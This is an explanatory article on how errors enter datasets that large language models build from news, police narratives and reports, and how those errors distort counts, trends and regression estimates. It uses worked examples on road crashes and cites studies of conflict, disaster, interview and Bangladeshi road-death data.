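# Building datasets for policy with large language models: how errors reach public analysis and how to check for them

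## What a model-built dataset is and where errors enter

A model-built dataset is one whose values a large language model extracted, classified or inferred from text or images. A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to respond to requests in ordinary language. When given a newspaper article and a list of questions, it returns the answers in a fixed form, such as the date, place and number of dead. The answers from a hundred thousand articles make a table whose entries an analyst can count and map. The source text is what the model reads, such as an article, police narrative, zoning code or patient note.

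People build these tables mostly because the official ones are incomplete, late or missing. For *Completeness of police reporting of traffic crashes in Nepal*, Khadka, Parkin and colleagues (2022) recruited six shopkeepers on three stretches of highway to write down every crash they saw or heard about for a year. The shopkeepers listed 110 crashes and the police 23. Together the lists held 117 different crashes, of which the police had recorded 19.7%, including only one of the 26 single-vehicle crashes. Nationally, Nepal's police counted 2,384 road deaths in 2016, while the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 4,622. *The uneven road to zero*, from World Road Statistics, reports that WHO's estimates exceed official figures in every region and that under-reporting is worst in lower-income regions.

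In other cases, records are slow to obtain or were never kept. *Durghotona GPT* (Chowdhury, Hossain and Islam, 2025) uses Bangladeshi newspapers partly because researchers wait so long for clearance to see police crash reports. *Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) uses news from around the world because no sensor network tracks floods the way one tracks earthquakes. In Colombia, the government made little effort to document the armed conflict systematically before the 2016 peace agreement. *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (Anderson, Benítez and colleagues, 2025) tries to fill part of that gap from 235,000 scanned newspaper articles.

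Gougherty and Clipp (2024), in *Testing the reliability of an AI-based large language model*, timed the reading of 100 short reports of plant disease. A human reader took 268 minutes and the model took about 5. At the human pace, one person could read the Colombian articles, but it would take more than five years of full-time work.

### One bus crash, six steps

Most of these projects follow the same steps: choosing sources, filtering out irrelevant documents, using the model to extract the fields, converting place names and dates, merging reports of the same event and adding up the results. An invented example shows what can go wrong. On Tuesday 1 April 2025, a bus runs off the road near the town of Marsden, killing four people and sending eleven to hospital. On Friday 4 April, a regional newspaper reports that the bus crashed "last Tuesday" near Marsden. The country has two towns called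 Marsden, in different districts.

The crash can enter the dataset only if a newspaper on the list wrote about it, and often none did. Source coverage is the share of real events that appear in the source text. *News Coverage of Older Drivers' Fatal Car Crashes* (Ichikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) checked Japan's two best-selling newspapers against police records of 12,987 fatal crashes. One newspaper had reported 45% of them and the other 22%. Crashes that killed several people were more likely to be reported. Among crashes in which the car hit nothing and nobody else, the first newspaper reported 65% of those with a driver aged 30 to 69 and 29% of those with an older driver.

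The share of events that newspapers report also changes over time. Macmillan, Roberts and colleagues (2016), in *Trends in local newspaper reporting of London cyclist fatalities 1992-2012*, found that London's Evening Standard covered 3 of 51 cyclist deaths in 1992–94 and 31 of 40 in 2010–12. Deaths held steady at around 15 a year, but a model that read the newspaper's archive without error would still find a tenfold rise.

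The next step is filtering, because keyword searches return a lot of irrelevant text. For *Flood Event Extraction from News Media to Support Satellite-Based Flood Insurance* (2023), two experts labelled 1,380 articles that matched flood keywords, and only 400 of them described a real flood. A common remedy is to filter in two stages. The system in *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) first applies loose rules, which should keep every article that might matter, and then asks a language model a question about each remaining article. Either stage may discard the Marsden article.

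Anderson and colleagues kept an article only if OpenAI's GPT-4o mini judged it to be mainly about one specific incident. They dropped 59,380 articles that covered several, assuming that newspapers would also have reported each incident separately. If the bus crash appeared only in a weekend round-up of road deaths, it would be lost. Cutting long documents short can also lose events. In *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records*, Andreozzi, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) extracted disasters from documents held by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. They gave the model at most the first 12,000 characters of each document, but the median institutional report had 30,040. They rightly treat "no event extracted" as "not assessed".

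Then the model fills in the fields. Anderson and colleagues reread 514 articles and found that the model had recorded the location correctly for 98.6% of them, but the number of victims incorrectly for 10.3%. One article reported 14 dead and 23 injured, and the model recorded 14 victims. A model could make the same mistake with the Marsden report, where the number of victims could be read as 4 or 15.

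Models can also fill in values that the source doesn't give. Gougherty and Clipp told the model to enter "NA" where a report gave no infection rate, but for 53 of the 100 reports it entered 100% instead. That was an early Google model, long since surpassed, but GPT-4o mini also answered the questions about four of the 514 Colombian articles even though their scans were unreadable. So it helps to know the answer rate, the share of values for which the model gives a specific answer instead of "unknown". A high answer rate is a good sign only if the documents contain the answers.

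A database can't use a date like "last Tuesday" until someone converts it to a calendar date using the date of publication. If an article published on Friday 4 April says a crash happened "last Tuesday", a model could record 1 April or 25 March, which are in different months and quarters. Andreozzi and colleagues found 428 different free-form date expressions in their output. One was "past two years before 2010-10", from which a program that looks for a date will wrongly extract October 2010.

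Place names go to a geocoder, a program that turns a name into coordinates or a boundary. It returns its best match, which may be a different place with the same name. The geocoder found a match for 4,435 of the 5,463 place mentions in the disaster records, and the rest are missing from the map. Of 75 matches that the team checked by hand, 58 had the right place and extent, 16 had the right place but the wrong extent, and one had the wrong place.

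On Saturday a national daily reports the bus crash. One of the injured has since died, so this report gives five dead and ten injured. Unless something links the two reports, the dataset will record two crashes and nine deaths. Newsworthy events are normally reported many times. Eight of the London cyclists had between 10 and 31 articles each. Anderson and colleagues labelled duplicates by hand in 2,245 articles, trained a classifier on pairs of articles, and removed 27% of the collection, which left 78,685 events. (The 27% is consistent with a starting point of 107,445 articles, the paper's count after its first filter, only if the round-ups had already been removed.) On a test set with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, the classifier caught 95% of the matches but also joined 28% of the pairs that described different events. For the full run, the team chose a cut-off that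 brought the overall duplicate rate close to the hand-labelled one. This makes the total roughly right but doesn't show which events the classifier joined by mistake.

The last step is adding up the records, for example into deaths per district per quarter, and the totals depend on the definitions used. Japanese police statistics count a road death only if it occurs within 24 hours of the crash, and newspapers rarely report how long after the crash the person died. Ichikawa and colleagues found 69 fatal single-vehicle crashes by drivers under 30 in one newspaper, while the police counted 46, and they suspect that the 24-hour rule explains part of the excess. The fifth Marsden death would not count under that rule because it occurred several days after the crash.

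### Three layers of error

In *Data Quality and Inference Errors*, Biemer sorts the errors in any table into row, column and cell errors. Rows can be missing, duplicated or included when they don't belong, a column can contain something other than what its label describes, and a cell can be wrong or empty. For a model-built dataset, it is more practical to sort errors by what an analyst would need to find them.

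| Layer | In the Marsden case | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Source coverage | No newspaper on the list reported the crash | An independent list of crashes, from police, hospitals or shopkeepers |
| Extraction error | The filter discarded the article; wrong date, district or number of victims | A careful reader with the same articles, including the discarded ones |
| Merging and aggregation | Two reports became two crashes; the late death fits one definition and not another | A sample of reports linked by hand, and the definitions behind each total |

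The "accuracy" reported in a paper measures the middle layer, and usually only part of it, because someone rereads articles that passed the filter and checks the fields, as Chowdhury and colleagues did. Results for the other layers can be very different. The Colombian dataset had the right location in 98.6% of the articles checked. Yet when Anderson and colleagues compared it with the archive of Colombia's Center for Historical Memory, they could match only 11.5% to 19.8% of the archive's events, depending on how strictly they matched, and only 5.9% to 10.2% of the dataset's events. Dates explain some of this, since the archive begins in 1970 and the newspaper articles in 1992, and crude matching may explain more. Still, two lists of the same conflict that overlap so little are unlikely both to be nearly complete, and the 98.6% figure does not measure completeness.

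### The accuracy measures

Checking extraction requires reference labels, which are the values that trained people assign under written rules. For a yes-or-no question, the comparison between the model's answers and these labels fits in a table with four cells. In this example from Andreozzi and colleagues, annotators and GPT-5 each decided whether 217 document extracts reported a specific disaster. Four extracts that the annotators found unclear count as "no event".

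| | People: event | People: no event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: event | 165 | 11 | 176 |
| Model: no event | 6 | 35 | 41 |
| Total | 171 | 46 | 217 |

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model marks as cases: 165 / 171 = 96.5%. Computer scientists usually call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that the model marks as non-cases: 35 / 46 = 76.1%.
- Precision is the share of records marked as cases that are true cases: 165 / 176 = 93.8%.
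- F1 combines precision and sensitivity (it is their harmonic mean, which sits nearer the lower of the two): 2 × 165 / (2 × 165 + 11 + 6) = 95.1%.
- Cohen's kappa is the agreement left over after allowing for luck. Model and people agree on 200 of 217 extracts, or 92.2%. Had each handed out the same number of yeses and noes at random, they would still have agreed on (176 × 171 + 41 × 46) / 217² = 67.9%. Kappa is (0.922 − 0.679) / (1 − 0.679) = 0.76, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

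A model that always answered "event" would score 78.8% on plain agreement here and 88.1% on F1, but its specificity and kappa would both be zero. F1 leaves out the 35 correct rejections, so a high F1 alone is weak evidence that a filter rejects irrelevant text well.

Precision also depends on how common positive cases are. If a model with the same sensitivity and specificity as above classified 1,000 documents, 200 of which report a disaster, it would find 193 of those and wrongly flag 191 others, so precision would fall from 94% to about 50%.

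That fall probably did not occur in the UN documents themselves and instead reflects how the sample was drawn. Andreozzi and colleagues drew 167 of the 217 documents from those in which an earlier GPT-5 run had already found an event, so the sample contained many cases that were easy for the model, along with its own false alarms. They drew the other 50 at random from all the documents not already drawn. People found events in 14 of those 50, and the earlier run had flagged 11 of the 14 and no others. It therefore raised no false alarms among the 50, but its sensitivity was about 79%, not 96.5%. Fourteen documents are far too few to settle the figure, but they are enough to make 96.5% doubtful as a description of the whole collection.

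Fields such as place names have no natural "correct rejection", so papers tend to report precision, sensitivity and F1 for them. Scores can differ a lot between fields in the same record. GPT-5's F1 was 92.2% for the type of hazard. For places, it was 66.3% when the wording had to match exactly and 80.3% under looser matching. GPT-5 got the hazards, places and years all correct in 44.4% of the documents that reported an event.

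### Reading a document and remembering a statistic

All these measures assume that the model has a document to read. If the same model is asked for Nigeria's fertility rate in 2023 without a document, it has to answer from what it learned in training. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, reserve the word "recall" for this (a sense unrelated to sensitivity), as distinct from retrieval, where a search engine supplies documents. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, on American economic history. It gave unemployment and consumer prices fairly accurately back to the Second World War. For economic growth, it missed many of the short-term swings and blended the first published figures with later revisions, even when they asked for only one of the two.

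Newer models still have this weakness, and it is much worse for some countries than for others. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models the same 100 questions about population and health statistics for three countries. The three strongest models scored 66% to 79% on Britain and the United States, but none of the eight scored above 31% on Nigeria in any language. In a wider test on all 54 African countries, the team's best model answered 98% of questions on politics correctly and 26% of those on statistics. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model graded the answers and 81 of the Nigerian items come from a single survey report, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Anyone who wants a figure for a poorly documented country should give the model the document that contains it.

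A model extracting data from a document can also fill in values from what it learned in training. If the Marsden article leaves out the district, the model may supply one anyway, and the finished table will not show where it came from. The model that Gougherty and Clipp tested returned coordinates for 70 locations whose reports gave none. All but one fell in the right country, and three lay in water. Asking the model to quote the passage behind each value lets a reviewer check that value against the source. Andreozzi and colleagues found 72.0% of GPT-5's supporting snippets word for word in the source, and 47.2% of those from the newer GPT-5.4. Their instructions allowed paraphrase, so a snippet without an exact match was not necessarily invented. A snippet that does appear in the source may still not support the date or place recorded beside it.

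## How errors in records change counts, trends and estimated effects

Suppose a transport ministry has 100,000 crash records, 2,000 of which involve a cyclist, and uses a language model to find them. The model's sensitivity is 0.90, so it finds 1,800 of the cyclist crashes and misses 200. Its specificity is 0.97, so it wrongly flags 2,940 of the 98,000 other crashes. Altogether it flags 4,740 crashes, about 2.4 times the true number.

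The model labelled 96.9% of the records correctly, but its precision was only 38%, so most of the records it flagged had no cyclist in them. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns more generally that errors can distort later analysis even when more than 90% of the labels are right.

### Why the count comes out too high

The model's total has two parts. If p is the true share of cases, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then the model correctly flags Se × p of all records and wrongly flags (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). Together these make up the share that the ministry would report:

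p_obs = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

For the cyclists, the measured share is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.0474, or 4.74% instead of 2%. The 3% error rate on the other crashes adds 2.94 percentage points because there are 49 times as many of them as crashes involving cyclists.

Missed cases lower the total and false alarms raise it. With these error rates, the two kinds of error cancel out when about 23% of the records are true cases. The count is too high when the share is smaller and too low when it is larger. Even at 23%, a tenth of the flagged records are wrong, so a map of them would show cyclist crashes where none happened.

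Real projects have the same problem with rare categories. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) used 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, and Bangladeshis living nearby, about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews, and the team compared their labels on 19 themes with those from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two Llama 2 models. All three models flagged most of the themes too often. Although ChatGPT's labels were right 90.9% of the time, it found secular aspirations about 3 times as often as religious ones, while the sociologists found them about 1.2 times as often.

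### False trends

A count can also rise or fall when nothing on the roads has changed. Suppose the ministry switches in January to a new version of the model, with a specificity of 0.99 instead of 0.97. It still finds 1,800 cyclist crashes, but the false alarms drop from 2,940 to 980. The annual total falls by 41%, from 4,740 to 2,780, entirely because the model has improved. A minister could easily credit the fall to a safety campaign.

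The table compares this with some other changes. Sensitivity is 0.90 throughout, and specificity is 0.97 except where the model changes.

| What changes | True cyclist crashes | Flagged crashes | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 4,740 | |
| New model version with specificity 0.99 | 2,000 | 2,780 | −41% |
| 50,000 more records of other crashes | 2,000 | 6,240 | +32% |
| Cyclist crashes halve, total records unchanged | 1,000 | 3,870 | −18% |
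| Cyclist crashes double, total records unchanged | 4,000 | 6,480 | +37% |

The extra 50,000 records might come from a police force that has just started sending in its reports. Even if none of them involves a cyclist, the model will flag 3% of them as cyclist crashes. Real changes look smaller than they are, because the number of false alarms hardly changes. If cyclist crashes halved, the dataset would show a fall of only 18%.

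A switch between unrelated models could move the count in either direction. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of models that label text for social scientists, found that different models err in different directions, and warns that someone who changes models mid-project could reverse the conclusion without noticing. Running the new model on the old records would make the years comparable, but in the ministry's case the count would still be 39% too high.

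### Errors that differ between groups

The discussion so far has assumed that the model's error rates are the same everywhere. Error is called differential when its rate varies between the groups, places or periods that an analyst wants to compare. Suppose two districts each have 200 cyclist crashes, but the model's sensitivity is 0.9 in the first, where officers write full narratives, and 0.6 in the second, where they write only a line or two. Leaving false alarms aside, the dataset will show 180 cyclist crashes in the first district and 120 in the second, so the second will appear to have a third fewer. Writing style is a realistic cause of such differences, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists linguistic style and demographic group among the things that can make a model perform consistently worse.

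Equal error rates don't guarantee a correct ranking either. Suppose one district has 300 cyclist crashes among 5,000 records and another has 200 among 15,000. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 in both, the model flags 411 records in the first district and 624 in the second, which reverses their order. The shares stay in the right order (8.2% and 4.2%), but a ministry deciding where to send money may well use the counts.

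Ashwin and colleagues tested whether each model's errors, measured as differences from the sociologists' labels, were related to the speaker's refugee status, sex, education, income and other traits. For all three language models, the errors were related to these traits on many of the 19 themes, but for small classifiers that the team had trained on the sociologists' labels, they found a relation on only one theme.

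This test can also give a positive result when the model's error rates are the same for both groups. If a theme is rarer among refugees, a larger share of their answers can be wrongly labelled as containing it, so the average error differs between refugees and hosts. But apart from chance, equal error rates can only shrink a difference between groups, not create or reverse one, so the reversals the team found are stronger evidence that the error rates differ. In the sociologists' labels, low ambitions for a child's education came up more often among refugees than among hosts, by more than chance would explain. In ChatGPT's labels, the difference was reversed and small enough to be due to chance. ChatGPT's labels also suggested that parents had low ambitions more often when the eldest child was a boy, which the sociologists' labels did not support.

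GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are long out of date. They were also given machine translations, and a parent's aspirations are harder to classify than the presence of a bicycle. Current models should make fewer mistakes, but a higher accuracy score would not show whether the remaining mistakes fall evenly on refugees and hosts.

### Errors in an estimated effect

Policy analysts usually use regression to answer questions such as whether cyclist crashes are deadlier than others, or whether a new cycle lane made a road safer. A regression estimates how an outcome changes with one or more explanatory variables, and the estimated change is called the coefficient. Errors in a language model's labels affect the coefficient differently depending on whether the label is an explanatory variable or the outcome.

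When the label is the explanatory variable, random errors in it shrink the estimated effect, which statisticians call attenuation. Suppose 4% of cyclist crashes and 1% of other crashes are fatal, a gap of 3 percentage points. Only 38% of the crashes that the model flagged involved a cyclist, so 2.1% of flagged crashes are fatal. Almost none of the unflagged crashes involved a cyclist, so 1.0% of them are fatal. The estimated gap is therefore 1.1 points, a little over a third of the true gap. Random here means that fatal and non-fatal crashes of the same kind are equally likely to get the wrong label.

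Suppose the label is the outcome, and cycle lanes cut the share of crashes that involve a cyclist from 2.0% to 1.5%. If the model's error rates stay the same, the share in the dataset will fall from 4.740% to 4.305%. That is a fall of 0.435 points instead of 0.5, because the formula multiplies any true difference by Se + Sp − 1, here 0.87. The relative fall is distorted much more, from 25% to 9%, because false alarms inflate the starting level.

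The error rates may change. New cycle lanes might prompt the police to describe bicycles more carefully, raising the model's sensitivity from 0.6 to 0.9. The reported share would then rise from 4.140% to 4.305%, and lanes that had prevented a quarter of cyclist crashes would appear to have slightly increased them. If sensitivity fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the reported share would drop by 0.885 percentage points and the lanes would look far more effective than they were.

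*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) gives the general rule, which economists have known since the 1990s. When the model's label is the outcome, the bias equals the result of the same regression with the model's errors as the outcome. In the example where police reporting improved, the reported share was 2.140 points too high before the lanes and 2.805 points too high afterwards. The difference of 0.665 points turns a true change of −0.5 into an apparent rise of 0.165. When the label is the explanatory variable, the estimate is attenuated, with a further bias in either direction if the label is related to other causes of the outcome.

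An analyst can't tell from an accuracy score alone whether an estimate is sound. Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model's labels can be used safely in every possible regression only if they match the human labels on every text. A model that makes some errors may still be fine for a particular question, but the analyst has to know how those errors relate to the other variables in the regression.

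### Why a larger dataset doesn't help

*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) notes, in its review of earlier work, that treating predictions as observed facts can also make an estimate's stated uncertainty wrong. Analysts normally report a 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The usual interval accounts for chance in which records were sampled, but not for wrong labels.

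With 1,000 crash records, the ministry would report that roughly 4.7% of crashes involved a cyclist, with a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points. The margin would shrink to 0.13 points with 100,000 records and 0.04 with a million. The true share, 2%, lies outside all three intervals, because adding records narrows the margin without correcting the estimate.

Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, work out the same problem for a regression in which the model's label is the explanatory variable. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of records but the bias from wrong labels does not, so the usual confidence interval has about the right width but the wrong centre. When errors are few, the bias is proportional to the share of all records that are false positives. As a quick check on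 whether the bias matters, the team suggests multiplying this share by the square root of the number of records. The further the result is above zero, the less an analyst should trust the interval.

Their simulation shows that even a small share of wrong labels can make confidence intervals miss the true value. They generated 25,000 records, gave 1.2% of them the wrong label and set the true coefficient at 2. If the wrong labels fall evenly on cases and non-cases, they lower the estimated coefficient only slightly, to about 1.95. But with this many records the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is about 0.014, so the estimate is more than three standard errors from the true value. The 95% intervals contained the true value about 5% of the time. The quick check gives roughly 0.9 for this simulation and 9.3 for the ministry's crash records.

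Battaglia and colleagues also reanalysed 1.27 million American job advertisements from January 2022. An earlier project had used DistilBERT, a small language model, to mark which jobs allowed remote work. On 4,050 test advertisements, it made 39 false positives and missed 34 remote jobs, so it was right 98.2% of the time. The team estimated the pay gap between remote and other jobs within each occupation. The average absolute gap was 0.226 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 25%. After they corrected for false positives, it was 0.337, or roughly 40%. Only 17.3% of the uncorrected estimates fell within the corrected 95% intervals. The corrected figures are also estimates, but an error rate of about 2% was clearly too high to ignore. Two members of the team have since published a practical guide to such corrections, *Performing Valid Inference with AI/ML-Generated Covariates* (Christensen and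 Hansen, 2026).

### Results that depend on the model and the prompt

An analyst has to choose a model and write a prompt, and several choices may look equally reasonable. If they lead to different estimates, at least some of those estimates are wrong. In a December 2025 version of their paper, Ludwig and colleagues tested how much these choices matter, using 2019 news headlines covering 6,000 listed companies. Five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini and nano, labelled each headline as good, bad or neutral news for the company. The team gave each model nine prompts, which differed in details such as the reply format and whether the model was told to answer as a finance expert. They then estimated how share prices moved after good and bad news. The estimates differed in size, statistical significance and even sign, depending on the model and prompt.

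They had no human labels for the headlines, so they couldn't tell which estimates were right. They could check estimates for 10,000 bills from the US Congress, because trained people had already sorted the bills by topic. The team asked how a bill's topic relates to facts about its sponsor, such as party, and drew 1,000 random samples of 5,000 bills for each combination of model, prompt and question. Most combinations gave substantially biased estimates, and the 95% intervals often contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. A small set of human labels was enough to correct most of these problems.

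Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, ran a much larger test of how often a model's labels lead to the wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks that already had human labels, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels, using at least five prompts for each task. The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They tested each one with the human labels and again with the labels from every combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if only the model's labels or only the human labels showed a statistically significant difference, or if both showed one but in opposite directions.

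The best models reached the wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about 50%. Random conclusions would have been wrong about 62% of the time. GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. The 31% figure is the average of the error rates for these two kinds of case. Even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate of the size was off by 40% on average.

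Some of that 31% comes from the way the team counted. The cut-off for significance is a probability of 5%, so a result that moves from 4.9% to 5.1% counts as a wrong conclusion even though the estimate has barely changed. False positives were most common near the cut-off, where they approached 70%. The team also treated the human labels as free of error, although a second group of careful readers would probably have changed some of the borderline results too. But the models also got the wrong answer in cases where the human labels gave a clear one, and those errors are harder to attribute to the way the team counted.

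Wrong conclusions were less common when the differences between groups were large. The rate also varied widely by task, from as low as 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology. More accurate labelling generally reduced the rate, though in one task conclusions were wrong half the time even with an F1 score of 93%.

In a regression that Baumann and colleagues ran to predict wrong conclusions, the style of the prompt (how detailed it was and whether it included examples) accounted for about 0.1% of the explained variation. But a dishonest researcher who picked freely among the models and prompts could have produced a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. For 68% of the hypotheses with a real difference, some combination would have reversed it. Even with only the seven best models, false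 positives were possible for 70% of the hypotheses without a real difference. Probably no style of prompt is reliably safer than another, but any change of wording or model changes which records are wrong, so someone who tries enough combinations will find the result they want.

The 18 models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o families, and much stronger models are now available. Many of the tasks also required judgements about ideology, tone or framing. The 31% figure therefore can't be used to predict how a current model would perform at finding bicycles in crash reports. But the test does show that an honest analyst using a model with a respectable accuracy score can still reach the wrong conclusion.

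*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much uncertainty the choice of model and prompt adds. In two applications, rating the safety of chatbot answers and labelling political leanings, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. For the safety ratings, three models graded 141 answers from chatbots including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Differences between the grading models, including how they reacted to particular answers and prompts, accounted for 73% of the variance in the overall result. Variation from asking the same model the same question again accounted for less than 0.5%. Getting the same total from a second run of the same model is therefore weak evidence that the total is reliable.

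This uncertainty doesn't shrink with more records. Messing also had models pick the better of two chatbot answers in 4,676 comparisons, and used the average verdict across three models and five prompts as the target. A 95% interval based on a single model and prompt performed reasonably well with 100 comparisons per sample, but with 2,000 it contained the target only 78% of the time. This tested whether the models were consistent, and they could all have been wrong.

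Suppose the ministry tries three models, all with a sensitivity of 0.90 but with specificities of 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98. They flag 5,720, 4,740 and 3,760 crashes. The usual 95% interval around the middle figure extends about 130 either way, but switching to either of the other models changes the count by 980. An interval that allowed for the disagreement between models would reflect the uncertainty better. But averaging the three counts gives 4,740 again, which is still too high because all three models overcount. As Messing acknowledges, finding an error that the models share requires evidence from outside them, such as human labels.

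## Datasets of road crashes and road-safety policy

Durghotona GPT, by Chowdhury and colleagues, collects articles about road crashes from the websites of three Bangladeshi dailies, Prothom Alo, The Daily Star and Dhaka Tribune. A language model first separates reports of a specific crash from general articles, such as monthly totals or expert opinion, which the program drops. In a second pass, the model extracts eight fields from each remaining report: the date, time and place, the numbers killed and injured, the type of road, the vehicles, and whether a pedestrian was involved.

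The team checked the output by reading 195 reports themselves. GPT-4o got 91% of the values right, Llama 3 got 89% and GPT-3.5 got 76%. (Eight fields in 195 reports make 1,560 values, but the team counted between 1,608 and 1,644 for each model and doesn't explain the difference.) Newer models have long surpassed all three.

An analyst usually needs several fields of a record to be right at once. The errors were concentrated in the dates. An earlier project, which used a small language model called BERT on Chinese crash news, got the date right 64.1% of the time, and neither GPT-4o nor Llama 3 did better. So at most about 64% of the records can have been entirely correct. If the errors had been independent, 91% accuracy per field would have left 0.91⁸, or about 47%, of the records with all eight fields correct. Chowdhury and colleagues don't say whether their prompt included the publication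 date, which a model needs to work out dates such as "last Tuesday".

They also don't explain how they chose the 195 reports or describe any check on the articles that the first pass discarded. The program could have discarded a report of a fatal crash because the report also quoted the monthly total, and this error would not change the 91%.

For anyone counting deaths, a bigger problem is that the team describes no step for merging reports of the same crash, so a crash that all three newspapers covered could count three times. Merging the reports afterwards would be difficult because it depends on the dates being right. If each report has a 64% chance of giving the right date, and the errors are independent, two reports of the same crash will both be right only 41% of the time.

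### How many people die on Bangladesh's roads?

Three newspapers are also a small part of the Bangladeshi press. The Road Safety Foundation, a volunteer group, uses nine national dailies, seven online news portals, electronic media and its own sources. It counted 7,359 road deaths in 2025, according to Prothom Alo's *Road accidents killed over 7,300 people in 2025*. Jatri Kalyan Samity, a passengers' association that also works from news reports, counted 9,111, according to The Star's *In Bangladesh, over 9,000 killed in road accidents last year* (2026). The Bangladesh Road Transport Authority's official figure was 5,490.

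The Foundation's list has more crashes (7,584 against 6,729) and more injuries (16,476 against 14,812) than the association's, but fewer deaths. Duplicates could explain this, as could different rules about which crashes to include or how to count people who die in hospital days later.

*Over 31 Thousand Road Crash Deaths Estimated Annually in Bangladesh* (Mahmud, 2026) compares these counts for earlier years with estimates based on death records and the modelled estimate from the World Health Organization (WHO).

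| Source | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport authority, mostly from police records | 5,084 | 5,480 | 5,490 |
| Road Safety Foundation, mostly from news | 6,284 | 7,294 | 7,359 |
| Jatri Kalyan Samity, from news | 7,809 | 8,543 | 9,111 |
| Estimate from hospital death certificates | 13,357 | 17,429 | |
| Estimate from the national sample survey of deaths | 13,861 | 17,356 | |
| WHO model | 31,578 | | |

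People compiled the news-based lists, which disagree widely. The lowest count for 2021, 3,775 deaths, came from the Accident Research Institute at a university in Dhaka. It is less than half of Jatri Kalyan Samity's figure and well below the police count. The choice of sources and rules matters far more here than whether a model is 89% or 91% accurate.

The sources also disagree about trends. Between 2021 and 2022, the official death count fell by 9% while Jatri Kalyan Samity's rose by 27%. In 2025, the official count rose by 0.2%, the Foundation's by 0.9% and Jatri Kalyan Samity's by 6.6%. Bonik Barta's *Bangladesh sees record road fatalities in 2025* bases its headline on an official increase of ten deaths, from 5,480 to 5,490. Mahmud gives the same authority's 2024 figure as 5,380, which would make the increase 110.

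For countries without reliable death registration, WHO estimates road deaths with a regression on national characteristics such as income, vehicles per person and road density. It fits the regression to data from countries with good registration, most of them rich. Mahmud argues that the results don't apply to Bangladesh, where huge numbers of vehicles are unregistered and speed limits have little effect. He considers WHO's estimate of 31,578 deaths there exaggerated and suggests about 15,000. He gives reasons to doubt the estimate but did not test it, because he could not obtain the model's coefficients or all of its inputs.

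Mahmud's own figure is uncertain too. The hospital estimate applies the share of government-hospital deaths caused by road crashes, 1.6% in 2022, to all deaths in the country. Hospital records omit people who die at the roadside, which would make the share too low, but they also omit many people who die of old age, which would make it too high. The civil register estimate, which Mahmud presents as a third source that agrees, applies the same hospital share to registered deaths, so it can't independently confirm the hospital estimate.

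Even the lower estimates for 2021 are more than two and a half times the official count. The fullest news-based list contained a little over half of that year's deaths by the lower estimates, and a quarter by WHO's estimate.

This matters for policy because Bangladesh has committed to halving road deaths and injuries by 2030. Half of the WHO estimate would be about 15,800 deaths a year, nearly three times what the transport authority reports now. As Sabbir Ahmad points out in Dhaka Tribune's *A nation faltering at the wheel* (2026), no institution has a duty to reconcile the counts.

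### What police narratives leave out

Police officers write narratives for ordinary crashes as well as newsworthy ones, so in this respect narratives are a better source than newspapers. But a narrative may leave out facts that the officer recorded elsewhere on the form.

Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, tested how much of the official record a model can recover from a crash narrative alone. They matched 4,194 narratives of fatal crashes in Arkansas between 2015 and 2025 to the state's database by date, time and road. Six models then filled in six fields and were told to answer "unknown" if the narrative didn't make the answer clear. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, two versions of GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5).

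The best model, GPT-5.5 High, agreed with the database on 38.5% of the values. A simple keyword search agreed on 57.1%. A rule that ignored the narrative and always gave the most common code agreed on 76.5%.

The models did better than this suggests, because the comparison counted "unknown" as a disagreement whenever the database had a specific code, as it did for all but 50 of the 25,164 values. A model that guessed "daylight" for every crash would have scored higher on that field than one that answered "unknown" when it couldn't determine the lighting. GPT-5.5 High gave a specific answer for 43.2% of the values, and 88.7% of those answers agreed with the database. Multiplying the two gives 38.3%, and the few values that were unknown in both sources bring the total agreement to 38.5%.

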